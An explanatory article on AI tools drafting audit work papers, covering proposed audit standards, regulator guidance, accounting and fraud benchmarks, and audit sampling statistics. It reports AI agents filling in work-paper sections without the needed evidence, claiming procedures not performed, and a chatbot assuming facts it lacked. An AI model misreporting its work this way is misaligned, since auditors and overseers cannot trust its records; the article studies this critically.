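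The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) aims for final standards in the last quarter of 2027. They would apply to financial years starting about 18 months after approval, so for many companies whose financial year is the calendar year, the first audits under them would probably cover the 2030 accounts.

The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's standard setter, summarises the proposed changes to ISA 500. Auditors would have to evaluate the relevance and reliability of information, which they now only have to consider. The draft lists five attributes of reliability: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility. Auditors would choose the ones that matter for the test at hand, and would then have to obtain evidence of reliability by testing controls over the information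 or in some other way.

For the £30,000 contract, authenticity would mean the customer really signed it, and completeness would mean there is no side letter. The auditor wouldn't have to consider the authenticity of every document. But another standard has a passage about accepting records as genuine that auditors could read as permission not to look very hard, and the IAASB would delete it.

The draft also makes explicit that information becomes audit evidence only after auditors have applied procedures to it. It is hard to tell when that has happened with an AI-drafted sheet. The auditor has arguably applied a procedure by running the tool if it actually compared the contract with the delivery note and the ledger, but not if it only wrote that it had. To tell the difference, the auditor needs evidence from outside the sheet, such as a log of the files the tool opened or a person's check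 of the same contract.

The most controversial change is probably to ISA 330. Auditors now have to perform substantive procedures on every material type of transaction, balance and disclosure, however low they think the risk is, and the draft would remove this duty. Substantive procedures are tests meant to detect misstatements directly, such as comparing revenue entries with contracts, while tests of controls check whether the company's own safeguards work.

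Suppose the machine company pays £5 million a year in rent under one simple lease. Its auditors currently have to test the rent because the amount is material. Under the draft, they could skip substantive procedures if they found no risk of material misstatement. They could also rely on tests of controls alone, but only if the risk is neither significant nor near the high end of the scale and the controls reduce it to an acceptably low level.

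In exchange, auditors would have to evaluate at the end of their testing whether the evidence is sufficient and appropriate for the risks they identified. The IAASB would also strengthen the rules on risk assessment and expects more documentation. It justifies the change by arguing that auditors now assess risk more rigorously than when it wrote the old requirement, so they can spend their time where errors are likely.

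That is reasonable for a simple lease, but it makes a mistake in the risk assessment more serious. If an AI tool helps with that assessment and misses a risk in the rent, the existing rule still requires someone to test the rent, but under the draft possibly nobody would. The final evaluation is a weak replacement for that test because it reveals little about an error the team never looked for.

The change would matter less for the machine company's revenue. International standards already presume a fraud risk in revenue, and auditors have to treat fraud risks as significant. The draft wouldn't let a team address a significant risk through controls alone, and a team that relied only on substantive procedures would still have to test individual items or transactions.

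The draft of ISA 520 could help with the unread sheets. An estimate used to look for misstatements would have to be precise enough to detect one, and auditors would have to investigate differences above a set threshold. The machine company's auditors could estimate revenue from the number of machines delivered, the price list and the active service agreements. If their estimate was £188 million, the £12 million error would be hard to miss. But they would have to build the estimate without the contract reader's figures, or it could contain the same error.

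### Principles or rules for AI tools?

The drafts contain few requirements specific to AI. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) argues that principles are the best way to keep standards relevant while technology changes quickly. The board would replace "automated tools and techniques" with "technological tools", and put guidance on using them in an appendix to ISA 500. It would also loosen the definition of substantive procedures to allow for techniques not yet invented. Auditors have often assumed that a company's automated controls work the same way every time, and the draft of ISA 330 has guidance on how emerging technologies might affect that consistency.

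The timetable supports the board's approach, because a detailed rule about the language models of 2026 would look dated by the time it applied. In *Audit evidence & Risk response* (2026), New Zealand's standard setter, the XRB, expects the drafts to support innovation and lead to clearer judgements about evidence. It also expects costs for new methods, templates and training, and more work documenting judgements, with a proportionately heavier burden on small firms.

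Small firms tend to license more of their tools, and the IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) notes that vendors usually limit what they disclose to protect their intellectual property. This makes it harder for firms to establish that a tool works as intended, and leaders of some smaller firms are reluctant to buy such tools because they fear regulatory scrutiny. A general duty on firms to evaluate reliability won't make vendors disclose more.

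The board has also chosen not to add specific documentation requirements to ISA 500, and is asking whether people agree. One argument for this choice is that ISA 230 already covers any kind of work, but firms could apply it differently. Two firms could use the same contract reader, and one could save the prompt, the model version and every output while the other saved only a spreadsheet of results. Both could sincerely believe that an experienced auditor would understand their file. A short list of minimum records for AI tools that produce evidence would resolve this difference with little extra effort, and it wouldn't have to mention any particular technology.

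For now, the board is putting the practical detail into guidance. People it consulted asked for sufficient explainability, appropriate evaluation of AI outputs and continuing oversight, according to the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026). In November the board released the first of four guides on AI tools, none of which will add requirements. The IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance* schedules the guide on using and overseeing tools within an audit for April or May 2027.

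### The tool's file and the audit's file

Britain has had more specific guidance since June 2025, when the FRC published its advice on documenting AI tools. The advice isn't binding, but it solves the problem of duplicated documentation. If 500 audit teams use the same contract-reading tool, they shouldn't each have to write a long explanation of how it works.

The FRC therefore divides the records in two. A central file at the firm describes what the tool does, when teams may use it, how the firm developed and tested it, what training is available and how the tool can be explained. It also lists when the firm approved and retired each version. If the firm bought the tool, it may not be able to get all of this information and can rely partly on independent assurance.

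Each audit file then covers what happened on that audit. It may record the tool's purpose and version, the input data and prompts, any changes the team made to the settings, why the tool suited the audited company and how the team used the results. The team should also show how it made sure the input data was complete and accurate. The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more of the record the FRC expects to find in the central file.

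US rules allow a similar division. AS 1215 lets firms keep records of some general matters, such as staff training, in a central place, but records specific to one audit belong in that audit's file.

The FRC is wary of excessive paperwork, which takes time away from the audit. A team that uses a language model for research and checks everything against the cited sources can document less about the tool. The audit file may not need to mention tools that only write first drafts of work papers, as long as an experienced auditor could understand the basis for the report without that information.

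That exemption is fine for a tool that tidies an auditor's notes. It becomes risky if the tool adds a claim about what the auditor did, such as "agreed to bank receipt". The machine company's contract reader clearly falls outside the exemption because it performs the test as well as writing it up.

### A file entry for one contract

The entry below shows what the file could hold for the £30,000 contract. The details are invented, and the company's financial year is 2025. The team ran the tool twice to see whether its results were stable, so the entry includes both answers.

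| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | Did the company record the right 2025 revenue for contract 4817? |
| Tool version | Contract Reader 3.2, with a fixed model version. The central file holds the test results and the firm's approval for revenue contracts. |
| Prompt | Revenue prompt 14, with no changes by the team. The full text is in the central file. |
| Sources | Signed contract, delivery note dated 1 January 2025, invoice, bank receipt and ledger entry, with links to saved copies |
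| Tool's results | 12 January 2026: £25,500, based on two years of servicing. 14 January 2026: £24,000, based on three years. The company recorded £30,000. |
| Checks by a person | The staff auditor read clause 7, which provides three years of servicing, and clause 9, which contains the two-year warranty. They matched the delivery date and price to the source documents and recalculated revenue as £21,000 plus £3,000. |
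| Preparer | J. Patel, staff auditor, 15 January 2026 |
| Reviewer | L. Osei, audit manager, 20 January 2026. Opened the contract and the delivery note. |
| Conclusion | The company overstated revenue by £6,000. The team added this to its list of misstatements and will look for the same billing error in other contracts. The first result is a tool error, which the team reported to the firm's central technology group. |

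Software could fill in most of these rows on all 10,000 sheets, but it shouldn't fill in the checks or the reviewer unless a person did the work. If the audit platform has an "approve all" button, the manager could sign all 10,000 sheets in a second, and an inspector couldn't tell which 360 someone had read.

ISA 230 doesn't require evidence of review on every work paper, so the team doesn't have to claim that someone reviewed a sheet nobody read. It can enter "none" in both rows and link to its reasons for relying on the tool. An outside auditor would then understand what happened, so the sheet would be adequate as a record. Whether it also counts as evidence depends on how often the tool is wrong.

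## How often are AI-generated work papers wrong, and in what ways?

KPMG said its AI audit matched the normal one "in most cases", but that doesn't help the machine company's audit manager estimate how many of the 9,640 unread sheets are wrong. The best public figures come from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models. These benchmarks don't test the audit firms' own tools, but one has tasks similar to a staff auditor's work.

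### Three scores for the same work

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on completing 45 blank work papers. These come from audits of six invented manufacturing and staffing companies, which the researchers modelled partly on statistics from confidential past audits. The audits average 179 files each, including ledgers, invoices, shipping records and bank confirmations. The agent also gets the audit plan and a template listing the procedures to perform.

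A work paper in this test covers a whole area of the accounts, such as cash or revenue. Auditors estimated that a person would need 2 to 12 hours to complete one, while the agents typically took 7 to 12 minutes. Eleven models each attempted every paper eight times. The researchers graded each attempt on about ten checks, such as whether the paper recorded a certain transaction correctly or reached the right conclusion. An attempt passed only if it met every check that applied.

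The table shows the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Checks met, on average | Attempts that met every check | Papers passed in all eight attempts | Papers passed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 69% | 44% | 87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 95% | 66% | 31% | 82% |
| Grok 4.6 | 91% | 47% | 18% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 44% | 18% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91% | 44% | 13% | 76% |
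| Kimi K3 | 86% | 29% | 0% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 28% | 18% | 44% |

Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, did best. It met 95.84% of the checks on average, but it met every check in only 69.17% of attempts. It passed all eight attempts on only 44.44% of the papers.

The 96% figure applies to individual checks. If each of ten checks had an independent 96% chance of being right, all ten would be right about 66% of the time, which is close to the 69% of attempts that the model got fully right.

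The 44% is the share of papers that passed all eight times, so it measures consistency. If every paper had the same 69% chance of passing each time, only about 5% would pass all eight. The actual share is much higher because 20 of the 45 papers passed every time, 6 failed every time and the other 19 had mixed results.

The 69% figure matters most to someone signing an audit report, because a partner normally gets one version of each paper and needs all of it to be right. Nine correct entries can't make up for a wrong conclusion. The 44% figure is more useful to the firm when it decides which work to give the tool, because a paper that passes only some of the time needs a careful review every time.

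Results also varied widely by area. Across all eleven models, 95% of attempts passed when the task was to check that a list of journal entries was complete, but only 8% passed for revenue and 4% for accounts receivable (the money customers owe). Even Claude Opus 5.5 met only 88% of the checks on revenue papers. The machine company's auditors are therefore using AI in one of the areas where it does worst.

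These rates don't apply directly to the 10,000 test sheets. A sheet for one contract takes far less work than a paper covering all of a company's revenue, so a much smaller share of the sheets should contain an error. But if just 1% did, 100 sheets would be wrong, and a reviewer who read 360 of the 10,000 would find only a few of those.

### Are the scores too low or too high?

In some ways the test understates what current AI can do. Nearly all the models ran at medium reasoning effort, which limits how much text a model generates to work through a problem. When Huang and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra to maximum effort, its share of fully correct papers rose from 44% to 71%, and the cost per paper rose from about $3 to $8. A firm would surely pay the extra $5 to save an auditor hours of corrections. The researchers also didn't test newer models such as Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2.

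In other ways, the test overrates the agents. The checks cover only selected parts of each paper, so a paper can pass with errors elsewhere. The invented companies also keep tidier records than many real ones, and an agent never has to chase a client for a missing invoice.

The scores also count small and serious errors the same way. A failed check might mean a wrong date or a missed £12 million, so a 31% failure rate doesn't mean that 31% of audits would reach the wrong opinion.

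The test has no human score because too few auditors completed the papers, and their experience varied too much, for the researchers to calculate one. Staff auditors also make mistakes, and they might fail a strict test on a ten-hour revenue paper too. The results show that AI work papers need correction, but they don't show that AI papers need more correction than a junior auditor's.

Seven of the eight authors did the work at Modus Audit, an audit software company that supported the research and has a commercial interest in how people see AI in auditing. However, the researchers published all the tasks and the grading code, so others can check the scores.

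### Can a second model fix the paper?

The benchmark's other 45 tasks test how well models review work papers. For each task, Huang and colleagues took one finished paper from a randomly chosen model and asked ten models to correct any errors while keeping what was right. Before review, 13 of the 45 papers (28.89%) were fully correct. After Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed them, 28 (62.22%) were fully correct.

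That is a big improvement for a few dollars a paper, but 17 papers still contained at least one error that the checks could detect. Most other reviewers did much worse. GPT-6 Astra, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each raised the number of fully correct papers only from 13 to 15. Every model improved the average, although some papers got worse.

Claude Opus 5.5 also did no better when it corrected someone else's paper (62%) than when it started from a blank one (69%). Each model reviewed each paper only once, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Still, an audit manager shouldn't assume a paper is reliable just because one program wrote it and another reviewed it.

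### Four recurring failures

Auditors also compared some of the agents' papers with reference papers and found four types of error that kept coming back.

Sometimes an agent's change to one part of a work paper made another part wrong. For example, an agent added figures to a table as extra detail, and the column total then wrongly included them. A reviewer who checked only the new figures would find them correct and miss the error in the total.

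Agents also stopped searching too early. In one case, an agent checked a schedule of shipments around the year end, didn't find the detail it needed, and concluded that the information wasn't available, even though it was in the full shipping log.

In other cases, the agent found evidence but chose a weak source. To check what customers owed, it compared the amounts with a list of cash receipts that the client had prepared, although the file contained a bank statement. The figures may well have matched, but the client could have made the same mistake in both records.

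The last failure is the most worrying for an audit. The agent filled in sections even when it lacked the information a procedure required, which Huang and colleagues call "reluctance to leave items open." One procedure covered events after the year end, such as a large customer going bankrupt in January. The client had provided no records for that period, so the agent documented tests of transactions from the year before. It should have written that it couldn't perform the procedure.

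An open item is useful because it prompts someone to ask the client for the missing document. Suppose 300 of the machine company's contracts have no delivery note. If the contract reader leaves the delivery date blank, the staff auditor will see 300 gaps and request the notes. If it enters the invoice date instead, the 300 sheets will look like the others, and nobody will know to request the notes.

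Chatbots showed a similar tendency in a 2025 test by ICAEW, a British professional body for accountants. ICAEW asked them to suggest performance materiality, a threshold that auditors set below overall materiality to allow for errors they don't find. According to ICAEW's *Testing gen AI platforms*, Claude proposed a high threshold, suitable for a low-risk company, partly because there was "no significant history of misstatements", although none of the chatbots had any information about past misstatements.

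It is hard to tell how often this happens. The FinancialAuditBench checks skip the parts of a paper affected by missing or faulty information, so that agents don't lose marks for defects in the test. The scores probably understate the problem, because real clients often forget documents.

The auditors also complained that the agents wrote at length about how they had reached an answer, often in sentence fragments, and were less clear about what the evidence showed. This slows review, so reviewers lose some of the time the agents saved to working out what they wrote.

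### Bookkeeping, fraud and false alarms

The accounts that reach the auditor may also contain AI work. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on month-end bookkeeping. The AI data company Mercor built the benchmark with Ramp, a finance software company. The 160 tasks are set at ten invented companies, and experienced accountants wrote an average of 14 grading criteria for each task.

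The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria and completed 9.5% of attempts without error. No model got more than 2.6% of tasks right in all eight attempts. These figures are low partly because the researchers chose to keep the companies whose tasks were hardest for AI, so the results are better read as scores on a difficult test than as the error rate of ordinary bookkeeping.

In one published example that would worry an auditor, a law firm had recorded $23,500 of fees for outside lawyers as an ordinary expense instead of as an asset (costs advanced for a client). The fees were missing from both the ledger of such advances and the balance for advances in the main accounts. Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, compared the two, found that both showed zero, and wrongly concluded that the accounts needed no adjustment.

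The researchers examined 74 failed attempts by the three best models and found that most were failures of reasoning and none involved a problem using software. The models usually had the right documents but applied the wrong logic to them. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission to spend restricted money.

The researchers also tested letting a model hand parts of a task to other agents, but scores rose by only 1.2 percentage points on average. An audit firm's platform may have better instructions and checks than this setup did, but the result gives little reason to expect that adding agents will remove the errors.

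Better models have helped more. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* shows that the top score had risen to 71.5% by November 2026, achieved by Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The newer test has 100 tasks instead of 160, so this score isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that the best models still fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

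Fraud is a different problem because the people who prepare a fraudulent document want it to look normal. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) contains three tests built from US enforcement cases involving 84 companies. In one, eight models judged whether each of 294 passages from company reports was misleading. All the passages were, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 flagged only 4%, and the best model, from the open Qwen series, flagged 25%.

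In the first test, the models saw only the passage. A human auditor would also struggle to tell from a sentence about strong demand that a company had booked its sales too early. In the second test, the models had the original and corrected financial figures as well as management's explanation, and they recognised between 97% and 100% of the 34 explanations as misleading. But an auditor doesn't have the corrected figures while the fraud is going on. The third test asked models to sort cases into five types of manipulation, and the best model got 52% right.

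The first two tests contain no honest examples, so a program that called everything misleading would get full marks. These tests can't measure false alarms, which also take up auditors' time.

*Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) tested an AI agent on invented Brazilian tax filings for 60 companies. The agent looked for defects that a conventional program with fixed rules had missed. It found 9 more real defects and raised 123 false alarms.

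The researchers converted these results into costs, counting expected fines for each missed defect and 250 reais of wasted work for each false alarm. The combination cost more than the rules alone at 45 of the 54 companies where the two differed, although its average cost was slightly lower. A third approach, in which the AI model only transcribed scanned pages and the fixed rules did all the checking, was cheaper than the combination at 54 companies and more expensive at none. Theodoro and Theodoro call these results exploratory, but the results suggest that a contract reader could sensibly use AI to extract the price and the dates, and ordinary software to calculate the revenue.

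### The regulator's five kinds of deficient output

Benchmarks count errors, but reviewers also need to know what kinds to look for. The FRC divides the deficient outputs of language models into five kinds, which the table applies to the £30,000 contract for a machine and three years of servicing.

| Kind | What it means | Example on the test sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model made up information | The sheet cites a bank receipt that doesn't exist |
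| Omission | Information is missing | The sheet leaves out the customer's right to return the machine |
| Distortion | The output misrepresents the meaning or emphasis of information | The sheet calls a delivery date final when the contract calls it an estimate |
| Faulty reasoning | The argument or conclusion is illogical or has no support | The sheet counts all £9,000 of servicing as this year's revenue because the customer has already paid |
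| Inconsistency | The output contradicts itself, or an earlier output without good reason | The sheet says that servicing lasts three years but spreads the fee over two |

Some of these errors are much easier to catch than others. A reviewer can find the inconsistency by reading the sheet, and the hallucination by clicking the link to the receipt. But they can only find the omission by reading the contract, because nothing on the sheet shows that a return clause exists.

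The FRC points out that other parts of a system can fail too. If the software that reads scanned pages turns a 3 into an 8, the language model will use the wrong number, even if its reasoning is correct. An auditor can also misuse a good output. In one FRC example, a tool searches contracts for leases and summarises only those sections. The auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts and misses other obligations.

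### How small errors grow between steps

An agentic system passes work from one step to the next, so a small error can grow as later steps build on it. The FRC calls this combination risk. Suppose one agent reads a few of the machine company's contracts and notes that servicing usually lasts two years. A second agent assumes two years wherever a contract is unclear, and a third calculates the revenue. If that assumption is wrong for the 2,000 contracts that the company recorded incorrectly, the tool will find a misstatement of £9 million instead of £12 million because of one word in the first agent's note.

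Information can also be distorted even when every step works as intended. A contract might let the customer return a machine within 90 days if it fails a test. One agent shortens this to "90-day return right, subject to testing", and the next shortens it to "standard return terms". Both are reasonable summaries, but the auditor no longer sees a condition that could delay revenue recognition.

Agents may also use the same term differently. If one agent records the day a machine left the warehouse as its "delivery date", and another takes this as the day the customer received it, the sale of a machine that left on 30 December and arrived on 3 January could be recorded in the wrong year.

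An AI system can lose part of its instructions during a long task. A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so the system may repeatedly condense the instructions to save space. An instruction to test whether revenue is "in the right amount and the right year" could become "check the amounts". Every work paper after that point might be accurate but fail to test whether revenue is in the right year.

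The benchmarks provide little evidence about these risks in audits. Huang and colleagues tested each model alone with one tool, but the big firms are building platforms in which many agents share the work.

### One fault, thousands of wrong sheets

A common-cause error is one fault in a tool, prompt or model that makes many outputs wrong in the same way. The two-year default is an example. Such a fault can come from a badly written prompt template, a model update, or a weakness the model has always had.

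In the FRC's example of a bad prompt, an auditor asks a tool to evaluate a company's controls one by one and then add up the results, but doesn't ask it to look for weaknesses that several controls share. The tool may then rate the controls as a whole too highly. If the firm puts this prompt in a template, the problem affects every audit that uses the template instead of just one.

Human mistakes tend to be more scattered. One junior misreads a date, another copies the wrong price, and a third forgets a discount. Some of these mistakes overstate revenue and others understate it, so they partly cancel out.

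Suppose 400 of the 10,000 sheets are each wrong by £1,500. If each error is equally likely to be too high or too low, the net effect will typically be around £30,000, which is trivial for a company with £200 million of revenue. If one fault makes all 400 wrong in the same direction, the net effect is £600,000. The error rate is 4% in both cases, so the manager can't predict the damage from the error rate alone.

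Like software, ten juniors will all make the same mistake if they attended the same bad training course, and a dishonest sales director can mislead all of them. AI tools also make scattered errors. In FinancialAuditBench, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had nearly the same share of fully correct attempts, but Kimi K3's results varied more between attempts at the same paper. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 18% of the papers every time and failed 56% every time. Kimi K3 failed 42% every time, and there was no paper it passed every time.

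A model that fails the same paper eight times has a persistent weakness with that paper, but it could still make a different mistake each time. Benchek and colleagues provide better evidence that models repeat a particular error. On one task, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of a new lease as the company's total. On another, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 took the same wrong figure from the same document. The three models come from different companies. The FRC reasonably suggests having a different model review the first one's work, since the two may have different biases, but this won't help when both make the same mistake.

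Common-cause errors are easier to correct than scattered slips, because finding one scattered slip gives the firm little help in finding the others. Once someone notices that the contract reader confuses warranties with service agreements, the firm can correct the prompt, rerun all 10,000 contracts and warn every other team that uses the tool.

Until someone notices, though, the fault can affect more audits than a junior's mistake would. Firms usually get their language models from outside vendors, and several firms may build tools on the same model, so a weakness in it could affect audits at competing firms in the same year.

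## What can a sample catch, and does testing everything help?

Before it had the contract reader, the machine company's audit team tested 50 of the 10,000 contracts. That would almost certainly have been enough to find the £12 million revenue error. The company recorded 2,000 contracts wrongly, so a random 50 would include about ten of them, and the chance of picking none is about 1 in 70,000.

If an error affected only ten contracts, the same random sample of 50 would miss all ten about 95% of the time, even if they were worth millions. Rare errors are a good reason to want a tool that reads every contract, but the tool makes its own errors, which people then have to find by sampling.

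### Samples of contracts, sheets and audits

People in the audit chain draw three different samples, and it is easy to mistake a good result in one for a good result in another.

| Sample | Who draws it | What they draw from | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | The staff auditor | The company's 10,000 contracts | Whether the company recorded its revenue correctly |
| Test sheets | The audit manager | The 10,000 sheets the AI drafted | How often the tool gets a contract wrong |
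| Audits | The regulator's inspector | The audits a firm has completed | Whether the firm's work meets the standards |

If a person tests 50 contracts by hand and finds no errors, that is evidence that the company's revenue is right, but it doesn't test the contract reader. A manager can test the reader by checking 50 of its sheets against the contracts. If the sheets all describe their contracts correctly, that is evidence that the reader is accurate, even if some of them show that the company got its revenue wrong.

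A person who compares a sheet with the contract and the ledger tests the tool and the company at the same time. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, covers a similar case, in which one sample tests both a company's controls and its recorded amounts. That sample should be as large as the larger of the two samples the auditor would otherwise have drawn, and the auditor should evaluate the two kinds of error separately. The standard doesn't mention AI tools, but the rule would suit them.

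An inspector's sample is much smaller. Suppose a firm uses the contract reader on 500 audits, and in 25 of them a fault spoils 40 of the 10,000 sheets in each. An inspector who picks ten audits at random has a 40% chance of picking an affected one. If the inspector then opens 20 random sheets in each file, the overall chance of seeing at least one spoiled sheet is below 4%. Inspectors can improve these odds by choosing audits that look risky, but they then can't use the results to estimate how common the fault is across the firm.

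### The chance of finding nothing

Suppose the contract reader misreads one of the machine company's contract templates, which puts errors in 40 of the 10,000 sheets. The error rate, p, is 0.4%, so a random sheet has a 99.6% chance of being correct. The chance that n random sheets are all correct is about (1 − p)^n. For 60 sheets that is 0.996^60, or about 79%, which leaves the manager a 21% chance of finding any of the 40. If the team checks 360 sheets, which is all it has time for, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 76%.

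The same formula shows how many sheets, n, the manager has to check for a clean result to be good evidence that the error rate is below p. For 95% confidence, a common target, the manager chooses n so that a clean sample would turn up no more than 5% of the time if the error rate were as high as p. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean sheets needed | Hours, at ten minutes a sheet | Clean sheets needed if reviewers notice only 60% of errors |
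|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 10 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 50 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 499 | 4,992 |

For low error rates, dividing 3 by the number of clean sheets gives almost the same answer. If the team checks 360 random sheets and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.83%, or 83 of the 10,000 sheets.

The last column accounts for errors that reviewers miss, because the formula assumes they notice every error in the sheets they open. If they notice only 60% of them, then when 1% of sheets are wrong, they find errors in only 0.6%, so they need 498 clean sheets instead of 299. Checking that many would take 83 hours, and the team has 60.

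AS 2315 lists population size as having "virtually no effect on sample size unless population is very small". Reading fewer than 4% of the sheets is therefore not a weakness in itself, since 360 clean ones would support nearly the same conclusion if the tool had produced 10 million. Population size matters noticeably only when the sample is a large share of it. With 10,000 sheets, ruling out an error rate of 0.1% would take about 2,600 clean ones, instead of the 2,995 needed for a very large population.

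All these figures are for samples with no errors. In an example from AS 2315, an auditor tests whether employees followed a control and can tolerate a failure rate of 5%. If a sample of 60 contains no failures, the auditor may accept the result, but two or more may be too many. If the true rate were exactly 5%, a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer failures about 42% of the time, so finding two does little to rule out that rate. For the test sheets, a manager who wants to rule out an error rate of 1% while allowing for one error should plan to read 473 sheets, not 299.

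### When a low error rate hides a large amount

A few large errors can matter more than many small ones. If the company wrongly recorded £200,000 on each of ten contracts, revenue would be wrong by £2 million, even though the error rate would be only 0.1%.

Auditors compare such totals with the tolerable misstatement, the largest error they can accept in the items they are sampling. They set it low enough to leave room for errors elsewhere in the accounts. Suppose the machine company's auditors set it at £2 million, or 1% of revenue. A random sample of 299 contracts has only about a 26% chance of including any of the ten large contracts.

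The auditors can do much better by picking individual pounds of revenue at random and testing the contract each pound belongs to. A £200,000 contract is then ten times as likely to be picked as a £20,000 one. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British edition of the international sampling standard ISA 530, describes this method as value-weighted selection. The ten large contracts contain 1% of the company's pounds, so a random sample of 299 pounds has a 95% chance of including at least one pound from them. If none of the tested contracts contains an error, the auditors can be 95% confident that revenue isn't overstated by £2 million or more.

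The method works badly for finding understated revenue. The less revenue a company records on a contract, the less likely the contract is to be selected, and a contract with no recorded revenue can't be selected. AS 2315 therefore suggests looking for missing sales by sampling shipping documents instead of recorded sales.

### How much the sample has to prove

A team doesn't always need 95% confidence from its sample, because other things also protect the accounts. Auditors use the audit risk model to think about this:

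audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that a material misstatement is in the accounts and the auditor misses it. Inherent risk is the chance that such a misstatement would arise if there were no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too.

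Suppose the machine company's auditors will accept an audit risk of 5% for revenue. Splitting prices between machines and servicing is error-prone, so they set inherent risk at the maximum, 100%. They believe the company's controls would catch a material misstatement about half the time, which makes control risk 50%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5), or 10%.

An appendix to AS 2315 divides detection risk between the sample and the auditor's other tests. If the team also independently estimates total revenue, and that estimate would miss a material misstatement 30% of the time, the sample can be allowed to miss it 33% of the time, because 0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5 × 0.3) is 0.33. The table uses risk levels from the appendix and applies the sampling formula to the machine company's £2 million limit.

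| What the team relies on besides the sample | Control risk | Risk that the other tests miss the error | Risk the sample may carry | Random pounds needed, if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 5% | 299 |
| Controls that catch half of such errors | 50% | 100% | 10% | 230 |
| The same controls and a revenue estimate | 50% | 30% | 33% | 110 |

The model's answers look more exact than they are. Nobody has measured whether the controls work half the time, and AS 2315 warns that the model isn't meant as a formula covering every factor. The model is mainly useful for making auditors state their assumptions, and AI weakens two of them.

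The model multiplies the risks because it assumes they are independent. Suppose the machine company uses AI to extract service periods from its contracts, and the auditors' contract reader tends to make the same mistakes. It might miss 10% of all errors but 60% of those the company's system missed. Audit risk would then be 1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, although the team would still calculate 5%.

The other assumption concerns non-sampling risk, the risk of a wrong conclusion for reasons other than the choice of sample. For example, an auditor may use the wrong test or fail to recognise an error in an item they examine. AS 2315 says that adequate planning, supervision and firm-wide controls can reduce this risk to a "negligible level", and the appendix assumes that it is negligible. When the standard first applied in 1983, a manager could supervise by reading every test sheet. A firm whose tool drafts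 10,000 sheets needs evidence that the risk is negligible before it makes the same assumption.

### What the sampling rules require

Neither ISA 530 nor AS 2315 sets a minimum sample size. ISA 530 requires a sample large enough to reduce sampling risk to an acceptably low level, and every item must have a chance of selection. Both standards let auditors choose between statistical methods and their own judgement. AS 2315 adds that a properly designed judgement-based sample will ordinarily be about as large as an efficient statistical one, or larger, so auditors can't use judgement to test less.

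These rules clearly cover a sample of contracts. They probably don't apply when a manager looks through AI-drafted sheets as part of a review, because AS 2315 defines audit sampling as testing some of the items in an account balance or class of transactions. Several of the rules would still be useful in that review.

Auditors can project the errors in a sample onto all the contracts. If ten of the 50 hand-tested contracts each overstate revenue by £6,000, the sample contains £60,000 of errors. The sample covers 0.5% of the contracts, so the projected error is £60,000 ÷ 0.005, or £12 million. A junior who only asked the company to correct the ten contracts would leave nearly all of the projected misstatement in place.

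ISA 530 also requires auditors to investigate the nature and cause of every error they find. If several errors share a feature, such as a product line or location, the auditors may test every other item with that feature. A manager who traces even one spoiled sheet to a misread template can ask for every contract on that template and find the other 39.

An auditor can treat a strange AI error as a one-off and leave it out of the projection only in what ISA 530 calls "extremely rare circumstances". The auditor must do extra work to establish with a high degree of certainty that the error doesn't represent the rest of the population. Running the tool again and getting the right answer wouldn't be enough, because the tool might have made the same intermittent mistake on other contracts.

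If an auditor can't test an item, for instance because the company has lost the delivery note, and no suitable alternative test exists, ISA 530 requires the auditor to count it as a misstatement. The rule can't work if an AI tool has filled in the missing delivery date with the invoice date.

### Choosing which sheets to read

Random selection is wasteful when the team has some idea where errors might be. The team can instead use stratification, which means dividing a population into groups of similar items and sampling each group. Suppose the machine company has used 25 contract templates over the years, and the reader misreads every contract written on one of them. A reviewer who opens one sheet for each template is certain to open one with the error. Those 25 sheets take about four hours, whereas a random sample of 60 would miss the fault 79% of the time.

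This works only if the team sorts the sheets by the feature that causes the fault. If the reader instead makes errors on pages from one old scanner, sorting by template may help little. A firm's central technology team is more likely to know about such features than an audit team that has used the tool on one company.

Reviewers can also choose sheets that seem riskier, such as those for the largest contracts, those that mention refunds, or those where two runs of the tool gave different answers. They will usually find more errors per hour this way. But if they find errors in ten of 40 risky sheets, they can't conclude that a quarter of all sheets are wrong, and if they find none, they have learned little about the other 9,960. ISA 530 lets auditors project results from one group only to that group.

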